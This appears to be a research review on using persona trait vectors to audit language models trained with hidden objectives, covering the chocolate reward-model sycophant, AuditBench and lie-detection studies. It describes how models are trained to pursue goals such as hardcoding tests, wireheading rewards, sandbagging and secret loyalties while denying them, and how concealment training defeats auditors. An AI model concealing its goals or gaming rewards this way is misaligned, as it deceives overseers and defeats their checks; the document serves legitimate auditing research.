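# Persona trait vectors applied to language models with trained hidden objectives

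## Hidden objectives, personas and directions inside a model

Persona trait vectors are directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy, deceptiveness or malice. Researchers can measure how strongly the activity points in such a direction while the model writes, and they can push it further in that direction to change what the model writes. Both techniques might help with auditing, the search for goals that a model pursues without disclosing them. To test this, researchers need a model whose hidden goal they already know, which they usually get by training one.

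The best-known example comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model that tries to please reward models, which are programs that imitate human judges and score a chatbot's answers during training. They invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high marks to any recipe containing chocolate. They then taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, that these flaws were real, and trained it to exploit most of them. The finished model did whatever it had learned that reward models like, including things it had not been trained to do.

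This model adds chocolate to recipes, even for omelettes and sushi. When a user asks why, it gives a vague answer about depth of flavour. This evasion also comes from training. Early versions readily said they wanted high scores, so the team trained the model never to give that reason.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download. In one printed exchange, the user asks the assistant what its hidden goal is. The assistant replies that it has no hidden agendas, but in the same message it follows another of the invented preferences, adding needless decimals, by writing that July has 31.0 days.

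A hidden objective is a goal or behaviour that researchers have trained into a model and that the model pursues but denies or does not mention when asked. It can be small. For example, *Did you lie?* (2026) describes models that tailor their answers to whether they believe the user is a man or a woman. They reason about this belief openly in their working notes but deny it in their replies.

Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams of investigators who did not know what was wrong with it. Three teams worked out the goal, and the key step each time was finding the training texts that described the flaws. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed. An auditor with a copy of a model but not its training data must work from the model's answers, which deny the goal, and from its weights and activations.

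### Layers, activations and directions

A language model takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It does this in a stack of layers; Llama 3.3 70B has 80. For every token the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer reads the list and adds something to it:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + (\text{what layer } \ell \text{ adds})$$

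After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. The list $h_{\ell}$ is the model's activation at layer $\ell$, and the residual stream is the running total that passes from layer to layer. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can copy the activation at any layer, or change it before it reaches the next layer.

A list of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Suppose a model writes a hundred flattering answers and a hundred frank ones, and the activations for the flattering answers lie mostly to one side of the others. The arrow from the middle of the frank group to the middle of the flattering group is then a direction for sycophancy. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) used roughly this method to find directions for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make up facts. It introduced the term "persona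 vector", which this report uses interchangeably with "trait direction". *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, 2026) later inventoried 53 traits and sorted them by whether a model shows the trait unprompted, shows it only when pushed, or resists the standard method altogether.

Two operations use the arrow. Projection reads it: the projection of an activation $h$ on a direction $v$ is the single number

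$$p = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

which tells how far $h$ lies along $v$. Steering writes to it. While the model is producing its answer, the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way.

An example with two numbers instead of thousands shows both projection and steering. Suppose the activation is $(3, 1)$ and the direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The projection is $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ moves the activation to $(4.2, 2.6)$ and raises the projection by 2, to 4.6. A second direction, $(-0.8, 0.6)$, is at right angles to the first, and the activation's projection on it is $-1.8$ both before and after steering. Whatever the model stores at right angles to a trait direction has no effect on the projection on that direction, and steering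 along that direction does not change it at the layer where the steering is applied.

Researchers therefore often need to check whether two directions overlap, and they usually measure this with cosine similarity. As *VIAS* (2026) explains in a related setting, a value near 1 means that two vectors point almost the same way, and a value near 0 means that they are nearly perpendicular. A "deception" direction with a high cosine similarity to a "rudeness" direction would be hard to read as evidence of deception.

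Steering is also the main way to check that a direction is related to the trait it is named after. When Anthropic's researchers steered a model along the evil direction, it began to talk about unethical acts, and when they steered it along the sycophancy direction, it began to flatter. In their tests, though, steering a fine-tuned model away from a bad trait also made it less capable. The same steering can also have different effects in different contexts because, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the effect depends on the activation being steered and on what the later layers do with the result.

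### The assistant as a character

The word "persona" in "persona vector" reflects the view that a chatbot is a character produced by a language model. Developers first pre-train the model to predict a huge body of text. Continuing a novel or a forum quarrel well requires some grasp of who is speaking and what they want, so the model learns to produce many kinds of speaker. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer adds. Fine-tuning on helpful dialogues makes one speaker the default. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that an AI assistant's behaviour is largely that of a single character, the Assistant, whose traits the model assembles from people and fictional figures in its pre-training text.

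Some direct evidence supports the idea that traits come from pre-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed persona vectors through the training of one open model, OLMo-3-7B. The vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pre-training and could still steer the finished assistant.

Researchers can even measure the position of the default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to play 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five different instructions, for 1,200 answers per role. A second language model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that were. They then took the resulting points, one for each role, and looked for the line along which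 they differed most. In all three models, fantastical or theatrical figures such as the bard and the ghost were at one end of that line, and sober professionals such as the reviewer and the consultant were at the other.

Lu and colleagues then located the model's ordinary, unprompted character, the default assistant, among the roles. They scaled each direction of variation so that the two outermost roles were at 0 and 1. The default assistant's distance from the nearer end was 0.03 on the main direction and between 0.27 and 0.50 on each of the next nine. They defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over all the roles. Projecting the model's activations onto this axis measures how close the model is to its usual character at a given moment.

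Steering along the axis changes the identity the model adopts. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen 3 32B normally replies that a laboratory at Alibaba developed it. When steered away from the Assistant end, it replies that it was born in São Paulo. Conversation alone can also move a model along the axis. Coding questions kept the models near the Assistant end, while conversations with distressed users or about the model's own nature moved them away from it. Models far from that end complied with harmful requests more often. Lu and colleagues prevented this drift by raising the activation's projection onto the axis to a typical value, only when it fell below that value. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on a set of role-play attacks, with no loss on tests of ability.

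Distance along the axis from the default Assistant character doesn't measure how good or harmful a model's behavior is, which limits its use for finding hidden objectives. The angel and demon personas lie about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gives more harmful answers. A model that put chocolate in omelettes but otherwise remained a helpful assistant might not move along the axis at all. Finding a concealed goal requires directions for more specific traits.

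### Two tests on a model with a known goal

Biologists study disease in mice and fruit flies bred to have it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposed the same approach for AI, deliberately training models to have a dangerous fault and then using them to learn how the fault arises and which methods detect it. The case for this is strongest with deception, because a researcher who finds no sign of deception in an ordinary model cannot tell whether it is honest or deceives well. With a model trained to deceive, the researcher knows the right answer in advance and can check whether a method finds it.

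The largest public collection of models with hidden behaviours is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret political loyalties. All 56 were trained not to confess. *Three types of model organism* classes them as worst cases, built in the hope that they would be at least as hard to catch as anything an auditor would meet in practice.

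Researchers can use trait directions to test a model with a hidden objective in two ways. They can check whether its activations project differently onto directions for sycophancy, deceptiveness or malice than those of a comparable model without the objective. They can also steer the model toward honesty while it answers questions about its goals, and see whether it discloses the objective.

Neither test requires the auditor to guess the goal, which is part of their appeal. Marks and colleagues did find traces of the goal inside their model. Some of the features active while it wrote a recipe full of chocolate related to flaws in reward models, and by switching those features on and off, the team showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. But someone had to recognise that a feature about reward models was suspicious in a recipe, whereas a rise along a deception direction would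 be a warning whatever the hidden goal was.

Models can admit to goals or faults they do not have. These admissions are false confessions, and a statement counts as a disclosure only if it correctly describes the model's actual hidden objective. Marks, Lindsey and Olah give an example of a false confession. They started a reply from Claude Opus 4 with words about taking care not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence by naming paperclip-making, a common goal of runaway AI in fiction. They thought it extremely implausible that anything in its fine-tuning had encouraged this goal. In *AuditBench*, models steered toward honesty also sometimes produced false signs of misalignment.

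The outcome of either test is hard to predict. Keeping a goal secret under questioning looks like deceit, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah expect a deceiving Assistant to use much the same internal representations that the model uses for deceitful people in its pre-training text. If so, the model's activations should shift along a deception direction when it denies its goal, and steering it toward honesty should weaken the denial. But *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results so far for deception directions on models that deny what they know.

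Alternatively, training may add the goal while leaving the model's character almost unchanged. The chocolate model is sycophantic toward reward models, and a direction built from insincere praise of users may be unrelated to that. The model also isn't malicious. Its secrecy seems limited to the assistant role, because when Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's lines too, the imagined user sometimes brought up the subject that the assistant avoided. Marks, Lindsey and Olah also leave open whether some goal-directed behaviour arises outside the Assistant character, where a measurement of the Assistant's traits could miss it.

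## How models are trained to hide an objective, and whether they know it

Marks and colleagues trained their chocolate model in three stages. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B with the same three stages, but they changed some of the methods, and this affected what the model learned.

### Documents, practice and concealment

In the first stage, both teams taught the model facts by fine-tuning it on documents instead of conversations, in imitation of pre-training. The documents describe a fictional world in which University of Oxford researchers discover, in December 2024, that reward models throughout the AI industry make the same systematic errors. Sheshadri and colleagues later reused a summary of this world as a template. In the summary, other laboratories confirm the finding, nobody can explain it, and a late-night television host jokes about chocolate recipes.

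One of the 52 errors in the fictional world is that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might explain a chatbot's behaviour. A model that aims for high scores from reward models therefore has a reason to hide this aim even before anyone trains it to.

In the second stage, the model practises exploiting the flaws. Marks and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on answers that a model had written under instructions to exploit them, and then used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning needs complicated software, so Sheshadri and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. For each question, they sampled six answers from the document-trained model. For four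 of them, they used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to tell the model to maximise its reward-model score without mentioning this. A second model counted the flaws that each answer exploited. The team then paired the two answers that exploited the most flaws with the two that exploited the fewest.

Both teams left five flaws out of this stage, so the model had read about them but had not practiced exploiting them. These flaws tested whether the model had learned to please reward models or had only picked up 46 separate habits, in which case it would have no reason to start exploiting the other five. Both finished models passed, exploiting the held-out flaws more often than they had before the practice stage.

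The result depends on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the high-scoring answers instead of using DPO, it exploited the practised flaws more, but the held-out ones less, than it had after training on the documents. They suspect this is because their filter, which was meant to remove every example in which a held-out flaw could apply, may have missed some in which the answer didn't exploit the flaw. Fine-tuning on those examples would have taught the model to leave held-out flaws alone. DPO would not have had this effect, because it learns only from the difference between two answers, and neither answer in a pair exploited a held-out flaw. Someone who tested the fine-tuned model only on the practised flaws could have concluded that it had a general goal when it had only learned specific habits.

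A harder test uses flaws that appear nowhere in training. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models prefer a feature such as bullet points, and then asked about a different article. In control versions, the article attributed the preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to favour the reward models' preferences over the controls grew by 11 percentage points during training. Llama showed only a small increase, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. The evidence for a general goal is therefore weaker in the open copy than in the original, which matters because the open copy is the one that outside researchers can examine.

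The third stage is concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude invent attacks to make the model reveal its objective and try them over several turns. Sometimes Claude could also write the opening words of the model's reply (prefilling). For each attack, the team collected answers that revealed the objective and answers that hid it, and used DPO to favour the ones that hid it. They had produced the hiding answers by instructing the model to "lie and say that you are not aware of any of that".

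In one printed exchange, a user asks why the assistant gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before concealment training, the model's answer attributes this to errors in reward models and mentions the Oxford study. After the training, its answer calls the format "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". In 100 attack conversations at each stage, the rate at which the model revealed its objective fell to nearly zero, even when the attacker already knew the objective.

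The concealment also spread to situations the training had not covered. Marks and colleagues could still get their model to reveal information about the flaws by having it write the user's lines (1.2% of samples) or continue a third-person description of an assistant behaving oddly (11.4%). On the Llama copy, both techniques worked before concealment training but almost never worked afterwards.

### AuditBench

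An auditing method tested on only one model might work only on models trained the same way. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 behaviours, combining two methods of instilling the behaviour with two methods of training the model to conceal it. All 56 models play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a fictional company, Nexus Research.

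Half of the models are transcript-trained. The team wrote the transcripts using a version of Claude Sonnet trained only to be helpful. They told it to play PRISM-4, show the behaviour where relevant and flatly deny it if confronted. It produced 3,000 conversations for each behaviour, including some borderline cases where the behaviour should not appear. The team added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would behave normally the rest of the time.

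The other half are document-trained. They learned from 40,000 documents per behaviour, which describe fictional evaluations in which testers saw PRISM-4 show that behaviour. At this stage the models see no examples of the behaviour in conversation, but they show it when a system prompt later tells them that they are PRISM-4. The researchers tested each finished model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and every model showed it more than ordinary Llama did.

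Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that, before concealment training, document-trained models disclosed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. The document-trained models disclosed more even though the instructions for generating their documents specified that PRISM-4 denies the behaviour. This is probably because they were trained on descriptions of the behaviour and can repeat them, whereas transcript-trained models have only practised the behaviour and have to put it into words themselves.

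Concealment training again began with automated attacks, this time on a Claude model playing PRISM-4. Whenever an attack produced an admission, another model rewrote the reply to remove it. Half the models went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on the rewritten replies alone. The other half went through Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses the rewritten replies as good examples and the original admissions as bad ones. KTO worked better, cutting disclosure to about 2% in document-trained models and 1% in transcript-trained ones.

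Sheshadri and colleagues later found a mistake in the KTO data. In about 11% of the training examples, the text to imitate was a user's message, so some models had learned to finish their own reply and then make up the user's next message. A test designed to provoke this fault found it in up to 66% of responses. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments, and KTO still produced the models that disclosed least. Such mistakes can mislead anyone comparing activations, because a trained model may differ from ordinary Llama for reasons unrelated to its hidden behaviour.

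How hard a model is to audit also depends on its training. The team gave an investigator agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, various tools and up to ten guesses at each model's behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on document-trained models with SFT concealment, but in 22% on transcript-trained models with KTO. A technique tested only on the first group could seem much more effective than it is.

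### Traits, goals and narrow habits

The 14 behaviours also differ in how closely they resemble what a trait direction could measure. Some are ordinary traits that would appear in most conversations, while others are aims, or habits confined to one kind of task. The table shows one way to sort them.

| Behaviour | What the model does | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Always flatters the user | Trait |
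| Defer to Users | Agrees with users who are wrong | Trait |
| Increasing Pep | Becomes much more peppy as a conversation goes on | Trait |
| Self-Promotion | Summarises information in ways that favour itself | Trait |
| Contextual Optimism | Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers | Trait, for some users only |
| Hallucinates Citations | Invents sources when asked about AI safety | Trait, on one topic only |
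| Emotional Bond | Steers conversations so that the user becomes attached to it | Goal |
| Secret Loyalty | Subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions | Goal |
| Anti AI Regulation | Casts doubt on specific laws about AI | Goal |
| Animal Welfare | Withholds information from users who might harm animals | Goal |
| Data Poisoning | Hides messages about AI welfare in text it believes to be training data | Goal, in one task only |
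| Reward Wireheading | Adds loopholes to reward functions, the code that scores an AI in training | Narrow habit |
| Hardcode Test Cases | Passes off code that only satisfies the tests as a full solution | Narrow habit |
| Defend Objects | Grows defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects | Narrow habit |

Some of these could go elsewhere in the table, since Animal Welfare might register on a direction for compassion and Emotional Bond on one for warmth. At one end of the table, a model that always flatters should project strongly onto a sycophancy direction. Its flattery is also obvious from its answers, and the investigator agent reliably found it just by chatting. At the other end, a model with a secret loyalty can be polite, sober and accurate in almost everything it writes, and none of the usual trait directions corresponds to favouring Russia. The chocolate model is closer to the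 secretly loyal model than to the flatterer.

All 56 models deny the behaviour, so if any single trait direction could work across the whole collection, it would be one for deception. Whether these denials are deceptive depends on what the models believe.

### Lies, false beliefs and reflexes

In *Did you lie?*, Alan Cooney and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. By this definition, a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training might instead have convinced it that the sky is green, or taught it to produce the sentence by reflex, with no sense that it is saying anything false.

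The Gender Secret models show why these are hard to tell apart. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues made the original pair from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They wrote 500 conversations in which a user asks about health, lifestyle or some other subject where gender matters. Every answer suits a woman in one model's training data and a man in the other's, but the text never states the user's gender, so the model has to infer it. Further examples train it to deny this knowledge, and ten times as many unrelated conversations keep the small dataset from distorting its activations.

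Suppose a user asks the female version whether it knows their gender, and it says no. There are three ways to explain this answer:

- It is a lie if the model represents the user as a woman, uses this to choose its answers, and denies it anyway.
- It is a sincere false belief if the model tailors its answers to women without being able to tell that it does so. When it says that it has no information about the user's gender, it is reporting what it believes about itself.
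- It is a reflex if training has simply attached a denial to questions about gender. The model then produces the denial without consulting any belief, and would do so whether or not it had a secret.

The words are the same in all three cases, but the activations may differ. A deception direction might respond to the lie, but there is no obvious reason for it to respond to the sincere mistake or the reflex. A detector that did not flag those two would be working correctly.

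Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate the distinction with animal behaviour. A dog that only wants to play in the garden may whine at the door. It may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining even when the owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably following a learned routine. By the same reasoning, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably responding to the name rather than trying to make Alice believe something.

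To separate the cases in a language model, Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation slightly and checking whether the behaviour follows the model's apparent beliefs. The results can be hard to interpret, because changing the situation can also change the beliefs. The researchers told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even when a user told it to stop role-playing, unless it was given strong contrary evidence or a prompt resembling a jailbreak. When they gave it far-fetched roles, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, the same request almost always made it drop the role. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case calling itself Qwen was not a lie.

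Role-play especially complicates AuditBench, because its models deny their behaviour while playing PRISM-4. A model that treats PRISM-4 as a part may not be trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who speaks false lines on stage is not trying to fool the audience. This comparison may not hold for a model that has accepted the identity, as Gemini apparently did. The benchmark's tests measure behaviour and disclosure, and neither measurement distinguishes the two cases.

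### The evidence that existing models know

In *Did you lie?*, the Institute's researchers surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms to see how well their makers had checked what the models believe. They concluded that none provides strong enough evidence to test whether a detector can establish what a model believes.

For three families, including AuditBench, they found that the makers had checked only that the behaviour appeared. Another of the three consists of models trained to underperform on tests. Their makers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning underperforming deliberately. Three other families had some check, but a model acting on reflex could also have passed it. One is Taboo, also by Cywiński and colleagues, a model that gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appears nowhere in its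 training data, yet the model may have learned which hints to give without representing the word as a secret.

The AuditBench models often disclosed their trained behaviour before concealment training, which Sheshadri and colleagues take as evidence that the models were aware of it. The 9% disclosure rate among transcript-trained models is more telling, because those models had not been given a description to repeat. But concealment training rewards a model for not mentioning the behaviour, and a model could satisfy it either by hiding what it knows or by losing the ability to put it into words. The researchers froze the weight changes that had instilled the behaviour and trained a separate set for concealment. This makes wholesale forgetting less likely, but the second set could still block the model's access to what it had learned from the first.

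Gender Secret had the strongest results in the survey. Cywiński and colleagues had tested their models on new two-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The models did about as well as ordinary Gemma did when told the gender, while Gemma scored close to chance without this information. The team also found examples of strong female-related signals in the middle layers of the female version as it refused to say whether it knew the user's gender. These examples were chosen for clarity, so they show that such signals can occur but not how often.

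The Institute's researchers then tried the models on tasks further from the training data, and the belief looked less stable. The version trained to treat users as women assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. A later version trained to treat users as men, from a lie-detection benchmark called Liars' Bench, assumed the user was a man 49% of the time. The tasks made gender relevant but didn't require the model to assume one, so the 49% figure is weaker evidence against a stable belief than it sounds.

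The Marks model was not among the seven because Anthropic has not released its weights. *Did you lie?* rates the evidence for it among the strongest in the literature because of the held-out flaws. That evidence supports the existence of a general goal, but it doesn't show whether the finished model could report the goal if it were willing to. There is reason to doubt that the Llama copy could.

Llama 3.3 70B gives unreliable answers about itself. The researchers put 22 yes-or-no questions to ordinary Llama and to a copy trained to exploit reward models. Ordinary Llama made four false admissions, including that it had a hidden objective. The trained copy also answered that it had a hidden objective, but it answered no when asked about a "secret objective" and yes when asked if it had a secret objective to take over the world. It denied most of the accurate descriptions of its training. Concealment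 training was meant to produce those denials, so they can't show whether the model lacks self-knowledge or is hiding it. Its admissions are no easier to interpret, because ordinary Llama also answered yes to two of the questions that the copy answered correctly.

When asked about four of the AuditBench behaviours, ordinary Llama also claimed to have them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two newer Qwen models did so in 2.5% or fewer. On 11 questions about sandbagging, Llama made three false confessions, while Google's Gemma 3 27B and two open OpenAI models made none. These rates are not directly comparable with AuditBench's disclosure rates, because the questions named the behaviour, while AuditBench counted only models that brought it up themselves. Still, a bare yes from a Llama-based model is weak evidence that it has the behaviour, and most of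 the models that researchers have used to test auditing methods are Llama-based.

### Models that write down what they deny

The Institute's team turned to reasoning models for firmer evidence of belief. These models write out working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that writes in its notes that the user is a woman, then tells the user it doesn't know the user's gender, comes much closer to a clear case of lying.

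The team used two such models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and seven hidden behaviours. Four come from AuditBench: Animal Welfare, Contextual Optimism, Hallucinates Citations and Self-Promotion. Two are the female and male versions of Gender Secret. The seventh, which is new, is deliberately doing badly at mathematics when the question is in English but not in another language. One of the 14 combinations did not lie consistently enough to be useful, which left 13 models.

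For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing what the model should do, what it should think in its notes and what it should deny. Claude Opus 4.7 produced about 2,000 questions, some meant to bring out the behaviour and others close to its boundary, and the researchers mixed in ordinary trivia. Qwen answered the questions with the system prompt in place, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the answers. The researchers then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned Qwen on the corrected answers, including the notes, to behave as though the prompt were still there.

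*Did you lie?* checked for belief in two ways. When collecting lies for testing detectors, it discarded any answer whose notes did not clearly show the hidden belief. The paper acknowledges a weakness in this check. The training data included the notes, so the model may have learned to write notes that state the belief without holding it, just as it may have learned the answers.

The second check addresses this with new tasks that require the models to use the belief without asking about it. The Gender Secret models had to translate sentences into languages where the verb depends on the speaker's gender. For an English sentence about going to the bakery, a model that takes the user to be a woman should write *je suis allée* in French, with the feminine ending. Across such tasks, the models based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the intended gender 60% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.6 78%. The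 mathematics models were given disguised math problems, such as a hedge-fund interview puzzle told entirely in words. On 94% of these problems, the models discussed underperforming in their notes. A reflex tied to the wording of the training questions would be unlikely to carry over this well to new tasks.

The researchers ran the second check only on the six Gender Secret and mathematics models. For the other seven, which have AuditBench behaviours, the evidence for belief comes from the notes. All 13 models also learned from answers written under a system prompt, so they may lie more like a model following instructions than like one whose goal emerged during training.

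Testing lie detectors also involves some circularity, whichever model is used. To prove that a model believes what it denies, researchers must find evidence of that belief, which is already a form of lie detection. Their test cases will therefore tend to be lies that some method can expose. On these models, this favours a judge that reads the notes, while detectors that read activations do much worse than they do on models merely told to lie. A model that kept its objective out of both its notes and its answers would test those detectors better, but it would be much harder to show that it was lying.

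## How a trait direction is computed and what it measures

The way researchers compute a trait direction affects what an activation test can detect with it. Many recent trait directions come from an automated procedure that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in Anthropic's *Persona vectors*. The procedure takes a trait's name and a short description and produces one direction for each layer of a model.

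### From a description to a direction

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, reused the procedure, and the education company DeepLearning.AI summarised it in *Toward Steering LLM Personality*. Together they give these steps:

1. The researchers describe the trait. Evil, for example, is behaviour that shows clear intent to harm others.
2. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes five pairs of opposed system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also writes a scoring guide and 40 neutral questions, such as one about how to treat animals. Half of the questions serve to compute the direction and half to test it.
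3. The model under study answers each question ten times under each prompt.
4. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model acting as judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. The researchers drop answers that do not fit their prompt.
5. For each remaining answer, the researchers average the model's activations over the answer's tokens, separately at every layer.
6. At each layer, they subtract the mean for the answers without the trait from the mean for the answers with it.
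7. They steer the model with the resulting directions and keep the layer where steering works best.

In symbols, let $h_\ell(x)$ be the average activation at layer $\ell$ over the tokens of answer $x$, and let $D^+$ and $D^-$ be the answers with and without the trait. The direction is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x),$$

and the projection of an answer is, as before, $h_\ell(x) \cdot v_\ell / \lVert v_\ell \rVert$.

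Suppose that activations have only two numbers. Three flattering answers have average activations of $(5, 4)$, $(7, 5)$ and $(6, 6)$, and three frank ones have $(2, 1)$, $(4, 0)$ and $(3, 2)$. The two means are $(6, 5)$ and $(3, 1)$, so the direction is

$$v = (6, 5) - (3, 1) = (3, 4),$$

which has length 5. The flattering answers have projections of 6.2, 8.2 and 8.4, and the frank ones 2.0, 2.4 and 3.4. A new answer at $(4, 3)$ has a projection of $(4 \times 3 + 3 \times 4)/5 = 4.8$, a little closer to the frank average of 2.6 than to the flattering average of 7.6. Even the frank answers have positive projections, so a single value means little until the auditor compares it with something, such as another model's answers to the same questions.

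The judge's scores let researchers discard answers that don't show the intended trait. If the model refused to flatter in the third case, with an activation of $(9, 0)$, and the researchers kept that answer, the flattering mean would be $(7, 3)$. The direction would then be $(4, 2)$, about 27 degrees away from the one above, and would partly be a direction for refusing. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) therefore kept a pair of answers only if the one meant to show the trait scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) also required a score of at least 50 for coherence.

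Subtracting the means removes whatever the two sets of answers share, such as being in English, but keeps any differences unrelated to the trait. If a model told to be evil also writes like a film villain, the direction will partly represent melodrama. The judge won't catch this because the answers are still evil.

Researchers also choose the layer in different ways. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) steered at many layers and chose the one that brought out the trait most while keeping coherence at 50 or above. Wu and Henriksson used the middle layer of each model. Zeng found that the best layer was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. These choices all aim at effective steering, and the best layer for steering may not be the best for reading a projection.

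### Evidence that the directions track traits

Chen and colleagues worked with two fairly small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and also ran some experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

Other researchers have reproduced their steering results, though not for every trait. Feng and colleagues computed directions for ten personality traits and had a judge score the steered answers from 0 to 100. With $\alpha = 2$, carelessness rose from 2.8 to 96.2 and nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8. Self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 20.8, which they attribute to safety training. Dependability started at 93.5, so it had almost no room to rise.

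To test whether projections could predict behaviour, Chen and colleagues wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. They measured the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. When the projection was higher, the answer generally showed more of the trait. An auditor would want to predict behaviour this way, but these prompts asked for the trait more or less openly, and a model with a hidden objective receives no such instruction.

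Their fine-tuning experiments come closer to that situation, because there the trait came from training. The team built datasets that give models bad traits. One contained mistaken answers to maths problems, and models trained on it became more evil and sycophantic as well as more prone to hallucinate. For each trained model, the researchers measured how far its average activation had moved along the trait direction:

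$$\text{shift} = \frac{(\bar{h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_{\text{before}}) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

In the two-number example, a move from $(3, 1)$ to $(4, 3)$ is a shift of 2.2. Across the trained models, the shift measured in each model correlated strongly with how much its answers showed the trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) revisits the maths result in its own experiments on training models against their beliefs.

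Chen and colleagues could also predict the change before training, by measuring how far the answers in a dataset differed along the trait direction from the model's own answers to the same prompts. They applied this method to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations. Models trained on the samples with the largest differences became more sycophantic than models trained on random samples, even after a language model had filtered out visibly sycophantic samples. Some of the samples that activated the sycophancy direction were requests for romantic role-play, which a reader might not consider sycophantic.

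This is their best evidence that a direction can detect something a reader of the text would miss, but it concerns training data. The finished models showed the traits openly, since the researchers measured them by judging the models' answers, and none had learned to conceal anything.

Later work suggests that the link between training and trait directions is also less regular than these results imply. Much of it studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more broadly. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied this in Qwen2.5 models. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which summarises that paper's results, training moved a 32-billion-parameter model along a misalignment direction when researchers used low-rank adaptation,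 which trains a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights on the same data.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found no general misalignment direction that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another. How evil an answer was depended largely on how close the question was to the training data in the original model's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. They argue that this kind of training is fundamentally different from changing a model's persona. If they are right, a model can learn to behave badly in the situations it was trained on without any general change of character that a trait direction could measure.

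Chen and colleagues do not know why a direction computed from answers that show a trait should also predict the effects of fine-tuning. They suspect that a persona persists over many tokens, so its recent expression predicts how it will be expressed soon after. They also ask whether linear methods work less well for some traits than for others.

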